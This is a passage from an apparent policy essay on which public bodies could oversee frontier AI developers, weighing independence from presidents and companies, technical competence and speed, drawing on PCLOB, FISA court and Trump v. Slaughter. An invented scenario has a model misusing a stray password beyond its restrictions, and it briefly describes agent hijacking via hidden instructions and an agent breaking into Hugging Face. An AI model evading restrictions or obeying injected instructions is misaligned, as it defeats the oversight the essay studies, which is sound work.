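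The standard of proof raises a related problem. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet make a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that pauses are likely. That policy is defensible for a dangerous government project, but a board that applied the standard strictly would set the speed of the whole program as well as check the engineers' work. She tries to limit this power by confining the board to technical safety and leaving strategy to others, which would keep it out of the kind of argument that the General Advisory Committee lost. She admits that the two can't be fully separated, because fear of a rival can affect how much risk an expert tolerates.

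If the plan were applied to private companies, a board that paused one company would leave its rivals running unless it applied the same rule to all of them, whereas a single government project has no domestic competitor. The board's members would be officers of the United States, so neither Congress nor a private body such as the National Academy of Sciences could appoint them, although the academy could suggest names. The more power they had over companies, the stronger the president's claim to dismiss them would be, which was the issue in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about a member of the Federal Trade Commission.

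### Private auditors

Experts could also examine developers without joining a government board. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want independent firms and nonprofits to check companies' claims about safety and security, much as accountants check their finances. These auditors would see confidential material, including a model's internal workings, records of how it was trained and minutes of safety decisions. They would also interview staff and examine how companies use AI internally, as well as the products they sell.

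The paper describes four levels of assurance. Level 1 is the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The leading developers should soon reach level 2, in which auditors see more confidential information and review the whole company. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at level 4, and levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Findings would expire when the facts behind them changed, and automated monitoring would continue between major reviews.

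Private auditors have some advantages over a government board. They can pay engineers market salaries, a president cannot dismiss them, and companies are used to sharing secrets with outsiders under contract. But the company usually chooses and pays the auditor, and may influence what the auditor examines and publishes. Brundage and colleagues suggest disclosure of financial ties, a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers, and new ways of paying for audits. They also propose that policymakers create an "auditor of auditors", modeled on the nonprofit body that supervises the auditors of public companies. This new body could withdraw a bad auditor's accreditation.

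Even a very good auditor cannot do everything a public overseer does. It can tell a company's directors that a model is dangerous, but it cannot order the company to stop using the model, and it has no duty to the public unless a law or contract creates one. The full report would go to the company's leaders and only sometimes to a regulator, while the public would see a summary or a redacted version. If no public body receives the full report, the company alone decides what to do about the worst findings.

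### The password before two boards

Suppose first that Congress has created an AI board with PCLOB's powers, and the two dissenting members of the developer's safety team tell the board about the stray password. The board asks for the logs, and the company offers a briefing instead. Three members vote to request a subpoena, and the Attorney General issues it 30 days later. The board already has the result of the classified government test, because a federal agency holds it.

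PCLOB took about seven months to report on the phone records and more than a year to report on Section 702. An AI board with more engineers might finish this study in three months. Its main recommendation is that developers keep such models off shared machines. One member dissents, calling the event an ordinary security mistake. The company accepts most of the advice but rejects the part that would slow its research, and by then it has replaced the model. The report still helps other developers, who read it and find passwords in their own shared files.

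Now suppose the board has the powers Hastings-Woodhouse describes, and Congress has extended them to private companies. The engineer who found the event in the logs can have the model stopped that afternoon, before the managers have settled on an explanation. To restore the model's access, the company must then make a safety case showing that the model will respect restrictions in the future. Its lawyers cannot simply say that the model touched nothing outside the company. The board reads the written dissent, compares the logs with the classified test and asks for an experiment with decoy passwords.

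The experiment goes reasonably well, and the three members who can vote are ready to let the research resume on fewer machines. One seat is vacant, and the fifth member cannot take part because she used to work for the developer. Congress required four votes out of five, so the model stays off.

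## Which overseers can stay independent

The expert board in the invented case kept the developer's model off because it could not find a fourth vote to turn it on. A president who wanted the research to resume could dismiss members until the rest agreed, and since June 2026 Congress has had little power to prevent that. The developer can apply gentler pressure by offering a member her next job or taking weeks to answer a question. Rules that protect overseers from the president often don't protect them from the company, and can make them more vulnerable to its influence.

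### What happened to the privacy board

PCLOB's history is the best American evidence on how small oversight bodies fare against presidents, because Congress tried two designs and neither held.

The 9/11 Commission asked for a board inside the executive branch to defend civil liberties during the fight against terrorism. In 2004 Congress put one in the Executive Office of the President, where its members served "at the pleasure of the President". When the board wrote its first annual report to Congress, the White House made more than 200 changes, according to the trial judge's opinion filed with the D.C. Circuit. It deleted a passage on anti-terrorism programs that intelligence officials thought might pose civil liberties problems. Lanny Davis, a board member, resigned over the edits and told a House subcommittee in July 2007 that independent oversight was impossible while the White House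 treated the members as its own staff.

The next month, Congress rebuilt the board as an independent agency and deleted the language saying that members served at the president's pleasure. But it did not require the president to have a reason for dismissing them.

That omission became important on January 21, 2025, the day after President Trump returned to office. A White House personnel official emailed two Democratic members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, and told them to resign within two days or lose their positions. The emails gave no reason. Trump had nominated both men in his first term, and the Senate had confirmed them unanimously. They refused, lost their seats and sued. Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) reports that a third dismissed Democrat, Sharon Bradford Franklin, did not join the lawsuit. Only Beth Williams,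 a Republican, remained on the board.

LeBlanc and Felten alleged that the dismissals were meant solely to deny the board a quorum and keep Congress and the public uninformed, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. The government answered that Congress had never restricted the president's power to dismiss board members. In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ruled for the two members. He conceded that the statute contained no express protection against dismissal but inferred one from the board's structure and purpose.

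Six weeks later, three D.C. Circuit judges suspended that ruling in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). They wrote that Congress must use very clear language to limit a president's power to dismiss officials. Courts had occasionally inferred a limit, but only for bodies that decide cases as a court does, and PCLOB only analyzes and advises. The full appeals court declined to reconsider. In October it put the case on hold until the Supreme Court had ruled on a similar dismissal (Bloomberg Law, *Appeal of Trump's Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir*, 2025). The appeal was apparently still undecided in mid-November 2026, when *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) urged the judges to side with the board.

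The delay has already settled Felten's part of the dispute, because his term had run out and the extra year the law allowed him ended in January 2026. If LeBlanc wins and Williams is still serving, the board will have two members, one short of a quorum.

The staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board can still publish with only one member in office. In April 2026 they issued a report on Section 702 surveillance, with facts legislators could use as Congress debated whether to renew the law. But the board's 2014 report on Section 702 also showed which conclusions the Republican and Democratic members shared and where they disagreed, which isn't possible when the only member has no colleagues to dissent.

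### Trump v. Slaughter

Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Congress can no longer protect many boards by limiting in statute when the president can fire their members, so this approach may not work for an AI board.

The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission, whose statute let a president dismiss commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump dismissed the two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued. On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled by six votes to three that this limit on dismissal was unconstitutional.

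Chief Justice John Roberts started from the Constitution's first words about the presidency, which give "the executive Power" to one person. He reasoned that a president needs officers to help carry out the laws, and that the president must be able to dismiss them because they use the president's power. He found support in the First Congress, where James Madison argued in 1789 that each officer should depend on the president and the president on the people. He also relied on *Myers v. United States*, a 1926 ruling about a postmaster.

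The Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), which had upheld a law barring the president from firing members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. The 1935 Court allowed this protection because it considered the commission's work partly legislative and partly judicial. Chief Justice Roberts replied that the commission writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them, and that all of this is executive power.

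Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with two colleagues, argued that the founders had disagreed about the president's power to dismiss officials and that Congress had relied on the 1935 ruling for 90 years. Her most important point for AI oversight is that a board's other safeguards depend on protection from dismissal. Without it, a president can get around a party-balance rule by dismissing everyone from the other party, cut long terms short, and leave a commission with only its chair. PCLOB's experience supports this point. Sotomayor also listed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among the agencies now exposed to such dismissals, and it is the most powerful of the bodies Hastings-Woodhouse used as precedents for an AI board with a veto.

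The same day, the Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, the central bank. In August 2025 Trump tried to dismiss one of its governors, Lisa Cook, over allegations that she committed mortgage fraud before taking office. In *Trump v. Cook*, five justices let her stay while her lawsuit continued, because he had not given her notice and a chance to respond. They also upheld the governors' protection from dismissal. The founding generation had kept the first two national banks free of presidential control, and the majority saw the Federal Reserve as the successor to those banks.

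The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) calls this the only exception so far and suggests that courts may look for founding-era precedents when other bodies seek an exception. An AI board has no obvious precedent from the 1790s. Its supporters could argue that AI safety, like the money supply, needs protection from short-term politics. Sotomayor asked why that principle should apply only to monetary policy, but she was on the losing side.

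### What Congress can still protect

The effect on AI oversight depends on what the overseer does and which branch it belongs to.

| Kind of overseer | Can Congress protect its members from dismissal by the president? | Could it order a developer to stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive board that can halt work | Almost certainly not | Yes |
| Advisory board in the executive branch | Undecided | No |
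| Expert office inside Congress | Probably | No |
| Federal court | The Constitution already protects judges | Yes, if someone brings a case |
| Tribunal outside the judicial branch, like the Tax Court | Undecided | Yes, if Congress gives it the power |

In *Slaughter*, Roberts wrote that an agency exercises executive power whenever it carries out a congressional mandate against private parties. An agency that orders a company to stop using a model does that. The board that Hastings-Woodhouse designed for a government AGI project would probably be no more independent, since approving each stage of a federal program is also executive work. The president could probably dismiss its members.

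Congress can still make dismissals less useful. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) mentions quorum rules and supermajority votes, which would force a president to keep some members of the other party or leave the agency unable to act. For an AI board, the effect would depend on whether developers need its approval. If they do, the board cannot approve research without a quorum, so a president who wants the research must nominate members whom the Senate will accept. If developers may proceed until the board objects, dismissing three of its five members ends the oversight. PCLOB's quorum rule worked this way, and the surveillance continued when the board had no quorum. But requiring approval would also stop harmless research whenever the Senate was slow to confirm someone.

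Another danger is that Congress creates a powerful board, a court strikes down its members' protection from removal, and the president gains control of the board's powers. In earlier cases the justices removed the unconstitutional protection and left the rest of the agency intact. The law firm Paul Weiss notes that they did not decide in *Slaughter* whether to do the same for the FTC. Congress could provide that an AI board loses its powers if its members lose their protection. That would keep a licensing power away from the White House, but it would give every developer a reason to challenge the protection in court.

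An advisory board has a better claim to independence. The majority left in place one part of the 1935 decision, that a body exercising "no part of the executive power" need not fall under the rule. A board that reads files and writes reports might qualify. But PCLOB's statute places it in the executive branch, and the Supreme Court said Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work but may not "foist" them on the president.

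The justices were also unclear about whether investigative powers are executive. Roberts quoted an earlier case that said powers to investigate and inform could merely assist Congress, but elsewhere he called investigative powers "quintessentially executive". An AI board that could itself subpoena a developer's logs might therefore lose the protection that a weaker board would keep. PCLOB cannot issue subpoenas itself, which makes it less useful against a company but easier to defend in court as independent.

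Putting the experts in an agency of Congress would avoid most of this. In *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), the law firm Gibson Dunn reads the decision as leaving room for legislative-branch agencies outside the president's control. The Comptroller General already works this way, serving a 15-year term that only Congress can end early. Such an agency could examine models and publish its findings, but under *Bowsher v. Synar* it could not order a halt.

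Even which offices belong to the legislative branch is in dispute. The administration tried to dismiss Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, whose office is part of the Library of Congress. The Supreme Court let her keep working during her lawsuit without deciding who was right. Congress would be wise to appoint the head of an AI office itself, so that no president could claim the power to dismiss the head because a president had made the appointment.

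Placing overseers in the judicial branch protects the independence of judges much more than that of experts. In 1989 the Supreme Court allowed Congress to place an expert commission there, but that commission writes sentencing guidelines, which judges use every day. Supervising AI laboratories has little to do with judging. Congress could still create a specialized tribunal like the Tax Court. However, the majority expressly left the Tax Court judges' protection from removal for another case, and Sotomayor could not see how that protection would survive the majority's reasoning.

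### Pressure without dismissal

Presidents have other ways to influence overseers, and these work most easily on executive agencies. Congress has not given CAISSI a permanent basis in statute, so an administration can reorganize it without new legislation. In November 2026 the center's staff were asked to report to a White House office. A reasonable argument for this arrangement is that several departments share responsibility for frontier AI, their leaders disagree, and only the White House can settle the matter. But officials there would learn of an inconvenient test result while the engineers were still writing it up, and could ask for changes before anyone else saw it, as happened with PCLOB's first report.

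CAISSI's engineers may be harder to fire than its leaders, because civil service law protects most career staff. But the Congressional Research Service says *Slaughter* may have made that protection less certain.

Inspectors general are supposed to expose this sort of interference. They investigate an agency from inside and report to both its head and Congress. A president may dismiss them but must give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them without doing so. The White House cited changing priorities, and supporters pointed out that President Reagan had also removed the inspectors general he inherited. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the dismissals were unlawful, but she declined to reinstate anyone because Trump could give the notice and dismiss them all again a month later. An inspector general at an AI agency would have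 the same month of protection, which might be long enough to finish a report and warn Congress.

No president can dismiss a legislator, but the executive branch can interfere with a committee's work. While Senate staff were preparing their report on CIA torture, agency employees searched computers that the CIA had set aside for them. The CIA's inspector general confirmed the searches in 2014, and the director apologized. Party loyalty is a more common problem. A chairman from the president's party can decline to hold a hearing.

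Judges are the best protected of the four, and the FISA court has ruled against the executive branch several times. But the executive controls when the public learns of the court's rulings. In *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues*, Rijo (2026) reported in late November that the court's March 2026 opinion renewing Section 702 surveillance was 72 days overdue for release when a privacy group sued to obtain it. In *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, Laperruque (2026) accuses the administration of breaking the law to conceal the court's criticism. Agencies can have good reasons to black out parts of such an opinion, but Congress was considering whether to revive the law at the time, and most of the law's critics could not read what the judges had found. A closed AI court would need the power to publish its own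 summaries by a fixed date.

### Anthropic and its largest regulator

The government's quarrels with Anthropic in 2026 show what can happen when the overseer is also a customer. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Defense officials argued that an elected government, not a contractor, should decide how the armed forces use their tools. That position is respectable, and the Pentagon could have acted on it by buying from another company. It went further and gave Anthropic the supply-chain label, which is intended for suppliers whose products an enemy might sabotage. Judge Lin later ruled that label unlawful.

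Officials gave a different reason for the June export-control order, which led to the 19-day shutdown. They cited a way around the models' safeguards that Anthropic considered minor. If the danger was as serious as officials believed, acting quickly was justified.

No public evidence proves that the order was revenge for the earlier dispute. But because the government kept its evidence secret, outsiders could not tell whether it acted for safety or revenge. An executive overseer that works in secret will face this suspicion whenever it restricts a company the president dislikes, even when the restriction is justified.

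Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority in *Slaughter*, described a related risk: a business out of favor with the White House might survive an investigation by one agency, only to face a new rule from a second and a prosecution from a third. A frontier developer already deals with the Commerce Department over exports, the Pentagon over contracts and the FTC over its business practices. The president now controls all three, so a developer has strong reasons to stay on good terms with the White House. This control may lead to lenient treatment of favored companies as easily as harsh treatment of those out of favor.

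### The democratic argument for presidential control

Roberts wrote that when officials use power badly, voters should know whom to blame and whom to dismiss. A board that paused frontier research could make the country miss a medical advance or lose a military lead. As with the hydrogen bomb, technical knowledge alone would not settle whether to accept those risks. If the board's members answered to nobody the public had elected, people who thought the pause was a mistake could do little about it.

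Protected officials are not free of politics either. Roberts quoted a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, now one of the dissenting justices, which said that officials whom Congress shields from the president tend to depend more on Congress. The protection also keeps bad overseers in office along with good ones. William Humphrey, whose dismissal led to the 1935 case, seems to have owed his seat on the FTC mainly to party loyalty, according to Gorsuch's opinion. His ties to northwestern lumber companies, which the commission had recently investigated, may also have helped. Keeping him in office would therefore be hard to defend as protecting expertise, and President Roosevelt had just won an election on a very different program.

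This argument is strong for decisions about how much risk to accept. It is much weaker for factual questions, such as whether a model evaded its supervisors, because an election cannot change the answer, and a president gains no legitimate authority by dismissing the person who reports it. Voters also can't blame the president for something they don't know about. When oversight is secret, they often won't know what happened, and a president can dismiss an overseer to keep them from finding out. The best compromise is to let someone who answers to voters decide whether to halt work, and to protect the people who establish the facts.

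### Money, jobs and access

Presidential control also changes how a company can influence an overseer. A developer that disliked an FTC investigation once had to win over several commissioners with fixed terms. Now it may need to persuade only the president, who can replace them.

Campaign money affects legislators most directly. Before the 2026 elections, Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among others, raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favor light regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. Members of Congress can therefore find industry money for either position, which is better than having it all on one side, but both sums come from donors with a stake in what a committee would oversee. Presidents raise money too, and their appointees know who gave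 it. Federal judges and expert board members don't run for office, although the politicians who choose them do.

The prospect of a job with a developer is a bigger threat to experts' independence. Few organizations employ people who can evaluate a frontier model, and the developers pay best. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the institute that became CAISI, later joined Anthropic. Such a move need not involve any favor, and companies benefit from hiring people who understand public oversight. But an official who hopes to make the same move has a reason to be lenient with developers while in office. Federal law generally makes senior officials wait a year before lobbying their old agency, but it doesn't stop them from taking the job. A longer ban would help, but it would discourage the engineers an overseer most needs from joining.

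Judges are much better placed to stay independent. Most stay on the bench until they retire, and they must withdraw from any case involving a company in which they own even one share. The experts who advise them, called amici, are more likely to have conflicts of interest, as others in the field are. An amicus who spends a few weeks a year on secret cases must earn a living the rest of the time, perhaps from a developer's competitor.

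Insecure tenure makes the problem worse. A board member with six guaranteed years left can risk annoying a potential employer, especially if this is her last job before retirement. If a president can dismiss her at any time, she has to think about her next job from the first day. *Slaughter* may therefore have made overseers more dependent on developers as well as on presidents, though it is too early to measure the effect.

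The most routine way for developers to influence overseers is to control their access. Developers share unreleased models with CAISI voluntarily, so an evaluator who publishes a harsh finding has reason to worry that the next model will arrive late or with fewer permissions. Committee staff face a similar choice when a company offers a friendly briefing and a subpoena would take months. A judge can order the company to produce the logs and punish it if it refuses, but a board with PCLOB's powers can do neither. A legal right to the material protects an overseer's independence more than strength of character does, because a company cannot withdraw what the law requires it to provide.

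Even with that right, overseers may rely on a company's employees to explain the logs and run the experiments. The SAFE AI Act would reduce this dependence by putting government evaluators inside the companies. They would see much more, but they could lose some independence by working every day with people who earn several times their salary and think well of the product. Nuclear regulators deal with the same problem by moving their resident inspectors from plant to plant. An AI agency could rotate its evaluators too, but there are so few frontier developers that evaluators would probably move between direct competitors, taking knowledge of one company's secrets to the next.

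## Which overseers can understand what they are shown

An overseer who needs a company's engineers to explain its logs can be misled even if the engineers are honest, because engineers are sometimes wrong about their own systems. OpenAI took days to realize that its agent had broken into Hugging Face. The NSA misdescribed one of its surveillance tools for more than two years, and FISA judges kept renewing the program based on that description. The FISA court's declassified opinions are the best record of how an overseer without engineers learns that a technical account is false.

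### The phone records

From May 2006 the FISA court let the NSA collect Americans' phone records in bulk, on condition that analysts look up a number's contacts only if they had a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that the number was linked to terrorism. The judges relied on this condition because nearly all the records were of people nobody was investigating.

The NSA also had an "alert list" of phone numbers, which its computers compared with the incoming records every day. In August 2006 the agency told the court that every foreign number on the list had met the standard, and it repeated much the same description in every later report through December 2008. But most of the numbers had never met the standard. In January 2009, 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list qualified.

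Judge Reggie Walton explained how this had happened in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009). An NSA lawyer drafted the first description and asked colleagues to make sure everything in it was "absolutely true", but nobody corrected it. The agency's lawyers and technical staff had understood the same terms differently without noticing, and the NSA admitted that no single person had understood the whole system.

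The judges learned of the error only when the government filed a notice on January 15, 2009. The next month, the Department of Justice (2009) conceded that the NSA's descriptions had been inaccurate. The court had required a report with every renewal, and an NSA official had vouched for the first one at a hearing. Questioning can expose a witness who is lying or unsure, but it is much less useful when the witness is sincerely mistaken.

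Once Walton knew about the problem, he scrutinized the government's claims closely. The NSA explained that some of its staff had thought the search rules covered only "archived" data. Walton wrote that this reading "strains credulity", since it would have let the agency avoid the rules by choosing when to archive. When the government offered new software safeguards, he pointed out that analysts had run searches on 280 unapproved numbers after an earlier fix, and that the NSA had just discovered a second tool that broke the same rule. He let the collection continue but barred most searches unless the court approved them case by case.

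Walton compared the agency's promises with its conduct and distrusted explanations that favored it, neither of which required an engineering degree. A judge could examine a developer's account of its safeguards the same way, but only if someone first told the judge that the account was wrong.

### The internet collection

In 2011 Judge John Bates was conducting the yearly review of Section 702 surveillance when the government sent the court a letter headed "Clarification". The court had understood that the NSA was collecting individual messages to, from or about its targets. In the letter, the government disclosed that the agency was also collecting whole "transactions", bundles of internet data that could include messages with no connection to a target. The NSA had done this since before the court first approved the program in 2008.

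The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion* describes the five-month inquiry that followed. Bates sent the government written questions, and his staff sent more after reading the answers. NSA employees then manually reviewed a representative sample of six months of collection, and Bates held a hearing to question officials about their statistics. In October he ruled that the agency's rules for handling the mixed bundles violated both the statute and the Constitution.

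An AI court could copy this method. A judge who doubted a company's claim that its model rarely evaded restrictions could order the company to have people read a random sample of the model's work. But the NSA did the counting itself in 2011, and an AI court without its own engineers would likewise have to leave the counting to the developer.

Bates complained in a footnote that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed a "substantial misrepresentation" about a major collection program. The first case involved the phone records. In the second, the NSA had collected data about internet communications without the court's authorization, which the agency discovered in its own review in 2009.

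The government made all three disclosures itself. It deserves some credit for that, but the court's rules also required it to correct misstatements. A closed AI court would need a similar rule for developers, with penalties for ignoring it. Even then, the rule would work only if someone at the company noticed the mistake.

*Amici Curiae in the FISA Courts* (Patel and Koreh, 2022) recounts how the Justice Department's inspector general found errors in the FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser, by comparing them with the bureau's own records. The department later conceded that at least two of the four surveillance orders had lacked probable cause. The inspector general also checked 29 other applications. The supporting files for four were missing, and the other 25 averaged about 20 apparent errors or poorly supported statements. The FBI reviewed 14 of the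 29 and counted 64 errors, only one of them material.

Peter Swire, a law professor associated with the firm Alston & Bird, has testified that the FISA court develops the technical understanding it needs to decide its cases. Walton's and Bates's cases support this, since both judges clearly understood the systems once they had accurate facts. The cases also show that judges can understand a system well and still not know that the government has left something out.

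### What technical amici have changed

The amici that Congress authorized in 2015 can be technologists as well as lawyers. The court named its first three technologists in October 2018. One of them, Ben Johnson, a former NSA computer scientist, had served in two matters by the end of 2019. Patel and Koreh found no public information about either matter. Chin's *Introducing Independence to the FISC* cites a March 2020 opinion showing that Johnson worked with a legal amicus on a case about surveillance of foreigners. Neither study reports that a technical amicus caught an error in the government's account.

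Amici have little chance to make such a discovery. The two FISA courts reported only 19 amicus appointments from 2015 to 2020, when the lower court was receiving about 1,200 applications a year. An appointed amicus also sees only part of the file. In 2015 Amy Jeffress, a legal amicus, wanted to argue that the FBI's rules for handling Americans' data differed from a version the court had approved in 2011, but she could not get the 2011 version. The court has refused at least one amicus's request to consult another member of the panel. Under these limits, an engineer could explain how a filter is supposed to work but not check whether it was switched on.

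Amici have still had some effect. One told Chin that a judge had used the amicus's questions to press the government for clearer answers at a hearing. From 2017 to 2020, the government withdrew or changed seven applications after learning that a judge was considering appointing an amicus. It may have realized that the applications were weak or decided to get the information in a way that did not need the court's approval.

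A 2024 law requires an amicus in the yearly Section 702 reviews, according to a fact sheet from ODNI, the intelligence director's office. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court explains that a judge can still decline to appoint one if doing so would be inappropriate or cause undue delay. The panel of eligible amici has not become more technical. In August 2026 the court's *Individuals Designated as Eligible to Serve as an Amicus Curiae* listed ten people. Four were technologists, all from cybersecurity, and the newest of them had joined in 2021. The two people added in February 2026 were partners at law firms.

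In 2026 the court ordered the intelligence agencies to re-engineer the tools they use to filter surveillance data so that the tools comply with the rules on searching for Americans' information, according to The American Prospect (2026), which cited the New York Times' account of government talking points. The opinion is secret, so the public cannot tell whether an amicus, the court's staff or the agencies themselves found the fault.

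### A senator without an adviser

On July 17, 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, attended a briefing on a secret surveillance program with the committee's chairman and their House counterparts. That day he wrote by hand to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney", according to CBS News. In the fuller text published by Emptywheel (2008), a national security blog, he said he felt unable to fully evaluate the program, "much less endorse" it, because secrecy rules kept him from consulting staff or lawyers on his own.

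When the letter became public in 2005, the committee's Republican chairman, Pat Roberts, said he was "puzzled" by it and disputed that Rockefeller had been deeply concerned, according to The Washington Times (2005). In an interview transcribed in The Hill's *Cheney Calls Rockefeller Wiretap Objection A ‘CYA’*, Cheney later called it "a bit of a CYA letter", meaning one written to protect its author. He recalled that nobody in the briefings had objected.

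Rockefeller's complaint about expertise could be valid even if the critics are right about his motives. If none of the legislators could ask an engineer whether the briefing made sense, their silence was weak evidence that it did. A senator briefed on an unreleased model under the same rules would be in a worse position, because most senators have at least used phones and email but probably wouldn't have used the model.

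Congress once had an office that could challenge an agency's technical claims. It created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972, under a board of six senators and six representatives divided equally between the parties. In 1984 the office published a study of space-based missile defense by the physicist Ashton Carter, who had access to classified research and later became secretary of defense. Carter concluded that a near-perfect defense was too unlikely to be the basis of national policy. The Pentagon asked the office to withdraw the study, but the office refused. Carter was able to check an agency's secret claims and report their flaws to Congress, which Rockefeller could not do.

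The OTA closed in September 1995, after the new Republican majority stopped funding it. Its critics thought its reports took too long and duplicated work that other bodies could do. It had roughly 140 permanent staff and cost about $22 million a year, so closing it saved only a small part of the federal budget.

Congress has rebuilt some of this capacity. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), its audit agency, set up a science and technology team in 2019 that has since grown to more than 100 people. The Congressional Research Service has its own specialists, and privately funded fellowships place technologists in congressional offices, usually for about a year. O'Keefe praises the work of the GAO and the research service but thinks that assessing AI systems would need a dedicated body, such as his proposed CAIRO. The GAO's auditors are used to examining government agencies, and their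 right to see a private company's records mostly depends on whether the company has a federal contract. They can write a good report on how AI models work, but checking the logs of a particular model is a very different task.

### Engineers who can run the model

Government engineers can test a system themselves instead of relying on the company's description. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which could browse websites and use software for a customer. CAISI's engineers had early access, which helped them learn how the product was built, and they then attacked the released version.

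CAISI's testers found two security flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections. They then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that the AI will read. The combination worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the customer on websites where the customer had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report and described the test that September.

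No judge or senator could have learned about this by questioning OpenAI's staff, because the staff did not know about it. But CAISI was testing a product sold to the public, with the company's help. To test an internal model properly, it would also need the company's in-house tools, the permissions staff had given the model and logs of the model's work. A copy on a government server might behave quite differently from one inside the company that could start training runs.

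Employing engineers does not guarantee an accurate account either. The NSA had thousands of technical specialists and still misunderstood its own alert list, perhaps because each person knew only one part of the system. A frontier developer's internal tools change faster than a phone database, so its staff could easily make the same mistake. Outside testers are most useful when they examine the connections between parts that different teams maintain.

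CAISI has trouble affording such people. The ordinary federal pay scale tops out a little below $200,000 a year, a fraction of what leading developers pay. In 2024 Congress set aside up to $10 million for the center's predecessor, and a year later Meta reportedly offered some individual AI researchers more than that. Agencies can borrow specialists from universities and nonprofits for a few years, but those people may never have worked with the systems that developers keep in-house.

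### Part-time experts

In comments to PCLOB, EPIC (2024) argued that oversight bodies need the technical capacity to review how intelligence agencies develop and train AI, because the risks of a method are unknown until someone studies it in depth. It also suggested that the board ask whether the systems keep audit logs, how often supervisors review them, and whether an independent party does the testing.

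A part-time board member could ask good questions like these, but the answers would soon be out of date. If a model gets new tools every week, a member who reads the file a few days a month is usually studying an earlier version. PCLOB's members included Edward Felten, one of the country's best-known computer scientists, but it had only one technologist on its staff. An AI board would need many engineers on its staff and members who could judge their work.

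Outside experts may be more useful working full-time for short periods than holding permanent part-time seats. A board could send in several specialists each year for the kind of three-week attack that David Rein made on Anthropic's monitoring, as long as its own staff later checked that the company had fixed the problems the specialists found.

The FISA court's experience suggests that seats on an expert AI board would go to former employees of the developers it oversees. Congress gave the court 180 days to choose its first amici, the outside experts who advise it. According to one of them, few lawyers had the right clearance and surveillance experience but no current government job. Three of the first five had worked for the Justice Department. Two of the first three technologists had strong ties to the intelligence agencies, and one had testified for the government in a lawsuit over NSA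 surveillance.

Such ties do not always make someone lenient. After the Carter Page affair, the court asked David Kris, a former senior Justice Department official, to assess the FBI's planned reforms. Critics attacked his appointment, but he told the court that the reforms "did not go far enough" and recommended more audits. The judge adopted some of his advice but did not order the extra audits. Kris's background probably helped him see where the bureau's checks were weak.

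A rule that barred anyone who had recently worked for a developer would exclude many of the people most likely to notice a missing log. A better rule would let them join the staff and tell colleagues where to look, but have someone else make the findings about their former employers. This rule would be difficult to apply if most of the staff came from the same two or three companies.

### What each would have to borrow

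Suppose the developer in the invented case tells its overseer that the logs record every password the model uses. The managers believe this, but one of the model's tools writes to a separate log that nobody reviews, much as the NSA had a second tool that its lawyers did not know about. The most reliable way to discover this is to leave a decoy password where the model can find it, watch the model use it, and then check the reviewed logs for the entry.

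An executive agency's engineers could run that test, but only on the system the company let them see. They would need a court's power to order access to the real one, and a rule like the FISA court's that required the company to correct its mistakes. They could also question people who disagree, as a committee does, since the two dissenting members of the safety team might already suspect that the logs were incomplete.

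A closed court could order the test and punish a company that obstructed it. But it would need engineers from an agency or a board to design the test and interpret the results. Those engineers should be permanent staff with access to the whole file. Congress could go further and put an engineer on the panel that decides, as the Netherlands has done for surveillance requests.

A committee would have to get nearly all its technical expertise from outside. CAISI has the most relevant experience, but it works for the president, so a committee investigating the administration's handling of a model would need CAIRO or a stronger GAO. Members would also need permission to take an expert into the briefing, which would require almost no resources and would have answered Rockefeller's complaint.

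An expert board is the most likely of the four to think of the decoy password without help. To use it, the board would need full-time engineers and secure computers like an agency's, and a legal right to enter the developer's systems. With only PCLOB's present powers, it would have to ask the developer's permission to place the password there.

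## Which overseers can act in time

An executive official can sometimes stop an activity the same day, but expert boards can be much slower. Leaving a decoy password where a model can find it might take an afternoon, yet a board with the powers of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) could wait 30 days for the Attorney General to answer its request to subpoena the logs. By then, the developer might have replaced the model. PCLOB published its second full report on one surveillance program nine years after its first.

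### From notice to decision

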